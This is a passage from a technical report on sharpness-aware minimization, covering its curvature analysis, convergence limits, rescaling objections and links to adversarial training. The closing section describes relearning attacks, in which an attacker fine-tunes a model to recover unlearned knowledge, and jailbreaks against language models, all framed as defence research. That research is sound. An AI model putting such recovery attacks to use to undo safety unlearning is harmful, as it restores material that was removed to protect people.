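- The average-direction loss, the mean of L(θ+v) over random v of length ρ, exceeds L by about ρ²/(2D) times the sum of the eigenvalues, where D is the number of weights.

The second result occurs because the direction of the gradient near a valley floor depends on which way the weights are displaced from the floor. If they are displaced slightly along the least curved direction, the gradient points that way too, and the shift v̂ raises the loss very little, even though it is meant to approximate the worst shift. An optimizer that actually minimizes L(θ+v̂) will find such points.

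Suppose a four-weight model has two flat directions and three possible minima, and the remaining two eigenvalues at each minimum are as in the table. With ρ = 0.1, the penalties are:

| Minimum | Nonzero eigenvalues | Worst direction | Ascent direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0069 |
| B | 3 and 2.9 | 0.015 | 0.0145 | 0.0074 |
| C | 4 and 1 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 |

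The worst-direction loss prefers B, the ascent-direction loss prefers A, and the average-direction loss prefers C.

SAM does not minimize the ascent-direction loss, because step 4 drops the derivative of the shift. Wen and colleagues proved that full-batch SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue, as the original objective was meant to do, and that SAM with a batch size of 1 reduces the sum of the eigenvalues. They write that the two approximations in SAM's derivation are each inaccurate, but that their combination "accidentally reveals the correct effect".

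A quadratic loss shows why. Let eᵢ be the displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ. Substituting into the four steps, one SAM update multiplies eᵢ by

1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖g‖₂

Far from the minimum the last term is small and SAM behaves like gradient descent. As the gradient shrinks, the last term grows, first in the directions with large λᵢ, until the weights jump across the valley. They settle into a regular bounce along the most curved direction, at a distance from the minimum of

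ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. At that distance the multiplier for the top direction is exactly −1. For eigenvalues 4 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier for the other direction is 0.8, so displacement there dies out. The gradient has then lined up with the top eigenvector without any explicit instruction to do so. Wen and colleagues proved that this alignment happens from almost every starting point when ηλ₁ is below 1, and extended it to more general losses.

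On a real loss surface, λ₁ varies along the valley floor. The gradient at the shifted weights contains a small component that points toward larger λ₁, so each update moves the weights the other way, by about ηρ²/2 times the slope of λ₁. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) describes the same process as bouncing across a ravine while drifting toward its wider parts. A noticeable change takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is 4,000 steps, or about ten epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

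When the model has a single output and fits the data, each example's loss curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. Averaging over examples gives the sum of the eigenvalues of H, which explains the result for a batch size of 1.

The proofs assume a small learning rate and radius, and minima that form a smooth connected surface. They don't cover the batch sizes of 128 or 256 that people use in practice, because the alignment need not hold for batch sizes between 1 and the full dataset. They also don't show whether reducing the largest eigenvalue or the sum of the eigenvalues improves test accuracy. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* lists the link between wide minima and statistical performance as its most important open problem.

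### Where the weight gradient vanishes

The shift ρg/‖g‖₂ is undefined when the gradient g is zero. Wen and colleagues show that if the points with zero gradient have measure zero, then for almost every starting point and all but countably many learning rates, full-batch SAM in exact arithmetic never reaches such a point. For the exceptional cases, their analysis lets the shift be any vector of length ρ.

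Small gradients cause more trouble, because the shift keeps its full length however short g is. In the one-weight model with η = ρ = 0.1, SAM never reaches θ = 2 and ends up jumping between about 1.989 and 2.011, where the loss is only about 0.0001. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) shows that practical SAM has this limit in general.

SAM can also settle at points that are not minima. Take the loss cos θ, which has a peak at θ = 0 and a minimum at θ = π, and start at θ = 0.05 with η = ρ = 0.1. Gradient descent moves away from the peak. SAM shifts the weight uphill by 0.1, past the peak to −0.05, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the update moves θ toward the peak, to 0.045. After eight steps θ has crossed zero, and from then on it bounces within about 0.01 of the peak. An exact search for the worst weight within reach would not help,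 because for every θ between −0.1 and 0.1 it would find the peak, where the gradient is zero, and θ would not move.

Along a direction with negative curvature −κ, the multiplier above becomes 1 + ηκ − ηρκ²/‖g‖₂, which is below 1 when ‖g‖₂ < ρκ. Full-batch SAM is therefore drawn toward maxima and saddle points when it gets close enough to them. Noise from small batches may help the weights escape, but this calculation does not include it.

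*The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* contains a two-weight example with no peak nearby. The loss is

w₁²/(1 + w₂²/2) + w₂²/2

Its only minimum is at the origin, and the valley gets wider as w₂ moves away from zero. With η = 0.2 and ρ = 1, starting from (0.1, 0.1), gradient descent goes to the minimum. SAM drifts toward the wider part of the valley until the slope in w₂ stops it. The weights end up alternating between about (0.2, 0.16) and (−0.2, 0.16), where the loss is about 0.05 instead of 0. The radius ρ is very large for this problem, which makes the effect easy to see.

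Two changes remove the difficulty. The first is to shrink ρ during training, and the second is to use the shift ρg without dividing by the length of g. Andriushchenko and Flammarion assumed both and proved that the average squared gradient norm goes to zero at the usual rate of 1/√T over T steps if ρ falls like T^(−1/4) and the learning rate like T^(−1/2). The shift ρg vanishes together with the gradient, and its first-order penalty is (ρ/2)‖g‖₂², the same squared form that results when the attacker is penalized for squared distance.

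| Method, 1,000 epochs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| SAM with the normalized shift | 3.94% | 19.22% |
| SAM with the shift ρg | 4.15% | 19.30% |

The differences are within the reported uncertainty, so SAM's benefit does not come from the normalization. Ordinary training had 4.75% error on CIFAR-10. Normalized SAM also came close enough to a minimum for practical purposes, reaching a final training loss of 0.0034, compared with 0.0013 for ordinary training.

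### Rescaling the weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to sharpness in 2017. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but can greatly change its sharpness. They used this to build arbitrarily sharp networks that generalize well.

A model with two weights, u and w, illustrates the size of the effect. Its output is u·w, the target is 1 and the loss is (u·w − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and both have zero loss.

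| Weights | Largest eigenvalue of H | Sharpness, ρ = 0.05 | Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200 | 0.25 | 0.0052 |

The last column measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size. This is the idea behind adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021 to address the rescaling problem. Rescaling doesn't affect this measurement, so a step that adds 3% to u and 4% to w has length 0.05 at both points. The step also changes the output by the same amount at both.

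In the one-weight model, ASAM is the same as adversarial training. Changing the input x = 1 by δ gives the output θ(1+δ), and so does changing the weight by a fraction δ. With a radius of 0.1, the ASAM loss is therefore the robust loss φ(θ) from the start of this report, including the kink at θ = 2.

Relative changes still leave some arbitrary dependence on scale because, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note, classification losses are also sensitive to the overall size of the weights. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by five leaves every decision the same, but it lowers even the adaptive sharpness on confidently classified examples, just as it lowers the input-gradient penalty. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) addresses such spurious reductions in sharpness for networks trained with cross-entropy.

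The rescaling objection does not apply to the flat network that did worse in the batch-size experiment, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained all their networks with the same weight decay and did not rescale any of them.

### Perturbing inputs and weights together

In the same year as SAM, Dongxian Wu and colleagues reached an almost identical update with a different aim. The method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) is meant to narrow the gap between training and test robustness that adversarial training leaves. It minimizes

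max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of the average over examples of [max over δ in S of L(θ+v, x+δ, y)]

The attacker first perturbs every image, and a second adversary then uses the attacked batch to perturb the weights. Training computes the weight gradient at the perturbed images and weights, then uses it to update the original weights. To first order, the objective is the average robust loss plus ρ times the length of that loss's weight gradient.

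Perturbing the weights as well as the inputs adds little computation to adversarial training, because the attack already accounts for most of it. A PGD-7 training step takes 16 passes through the network, and the weight perturbation adds two, or 12.5%. In ordinary training, the same two passes double the computation.

In the one-weight model, the extra maximum moves the best weight slightly toward the gentler side of the kink. Suppose ε stays at 0.1 and the weight can also move by up to 0.1. At θ = 2, which minimizes φ, the worst case is now θ = 2.1, on the steeper side, with a loss of 0.0961. The best weight becomes 1.99, where the worst-case loss is 0.0894 on both sides. Moving the weight there raises φ itself from 0.04 to 0.0437.

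Liu and colleagues had already linked larger input perturbation budgets to sharper minima in the weights, so flattening the robust loss plausibly helps more than flattening the clean loss.

Another question is whether SAM protects against input attacks by itself. There is a direct link for a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W. Changing the input by δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. The weight change

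V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂²

has the same effect, since Vx = Wδ, and its length is ‖Wδ‖₂/‖x‖₂. If the loss on an example stays low under every first-layer change of length ρ, it also stays low under every input change with ‖Wδ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖x‖₂. Flatness in the weights therefore implies some robustness in the input, more for large inputs and for first layers that amplify less.

The guarantee is weak for networks trained with SAM. It requires the exact worst-case weight perturbation for each example, while SAM approximates this with a single gradient step shared by the whole batch. The guarantee also fails for convolutional layers. They apply the same weights at every position, so changing the weights cannot reproduce an arbitrary change in the layer's output.

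A further limit of SAM is that a model can satisfy it by growing its weights, which does not make the model more robust to input changes. In a linear classifier, a weight change of length ρ lowers the margin by at most ρ‖x‖₂, whatever the weights are, while an ℓ2 input change of length ε lowers it by at most ε‖θ‖₂. With a margin of 2, ‖x‖₂ = 10, ‖θ‖₂ = 5, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, either change can lower the margin by 0.5. Doubling the weights doubles the margin to 4. The weight change can still lower it by only 0.5, but the input change can now lower it by 1, which is still a quarter of the margin.

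*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) studies the relation for deep networks, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) cites it as showing that SAM learns more robust features. The linear example suggests that this robustness is a side benefit of SAM rather than a substitute for adversarial training, because SAM has no term that controls how strongly the score responds to the input.

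### Language models: making unlearning last

SAM has been applied to unlearning in language models, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour while keeping its other abilities. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the model on a little relevant data to recover what was lost. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a real attacker chooses the perturbation v in SAM's worst-case loss.

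The SAM construction fits this problem closely. Let the forget loss be low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, and the retain loss be low when it keeps its other abilities. Training then minimizes

max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ+v) + retain loss(θ)

The uphill step on the forget loss moves the weights toward restoring the unwanted material, much as an attacker's first fine-tuning steps would. The weight update then lowers the forget loss at those perturbed weights.

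*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) compares SAM with other ways of smoothing the loss during unlearning. Smoothing improved robustness significantly, and SAM was a particularly effective defence against relearning. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Jailbreaks change the input, not the weights, so this result is consistent with the first-layer argument. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* applies the idea to models that handle both images and text, to erase their hallucinations.

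The extra computation depends on which losses use the shifted weights. If an unlearning step needs one gradient for the forget loss and one for the retain loss, adding SAM to the forget loss raises the number of gradients from two to three, a 50% increase. Shifting the weights for both losses would double the number to four.

The radius limits how much protection such training can provide. An attacker who fine-tunes for 100 steps, each moving the weights 0.01 in roughly the same direction, moves them about 1 in total, or 20 times SAM's default radius. Low forget loss within 0.05 of the trained weights does not rule out recovery at that distance. A larger ρ covers more of the attacker's path but makes the one-step approximation of the worst case less accurate. The curvature experiments on input attacks suggest that defences of this type need testing against fine-tuning runs that are longer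 and tuned differently from those used in training.
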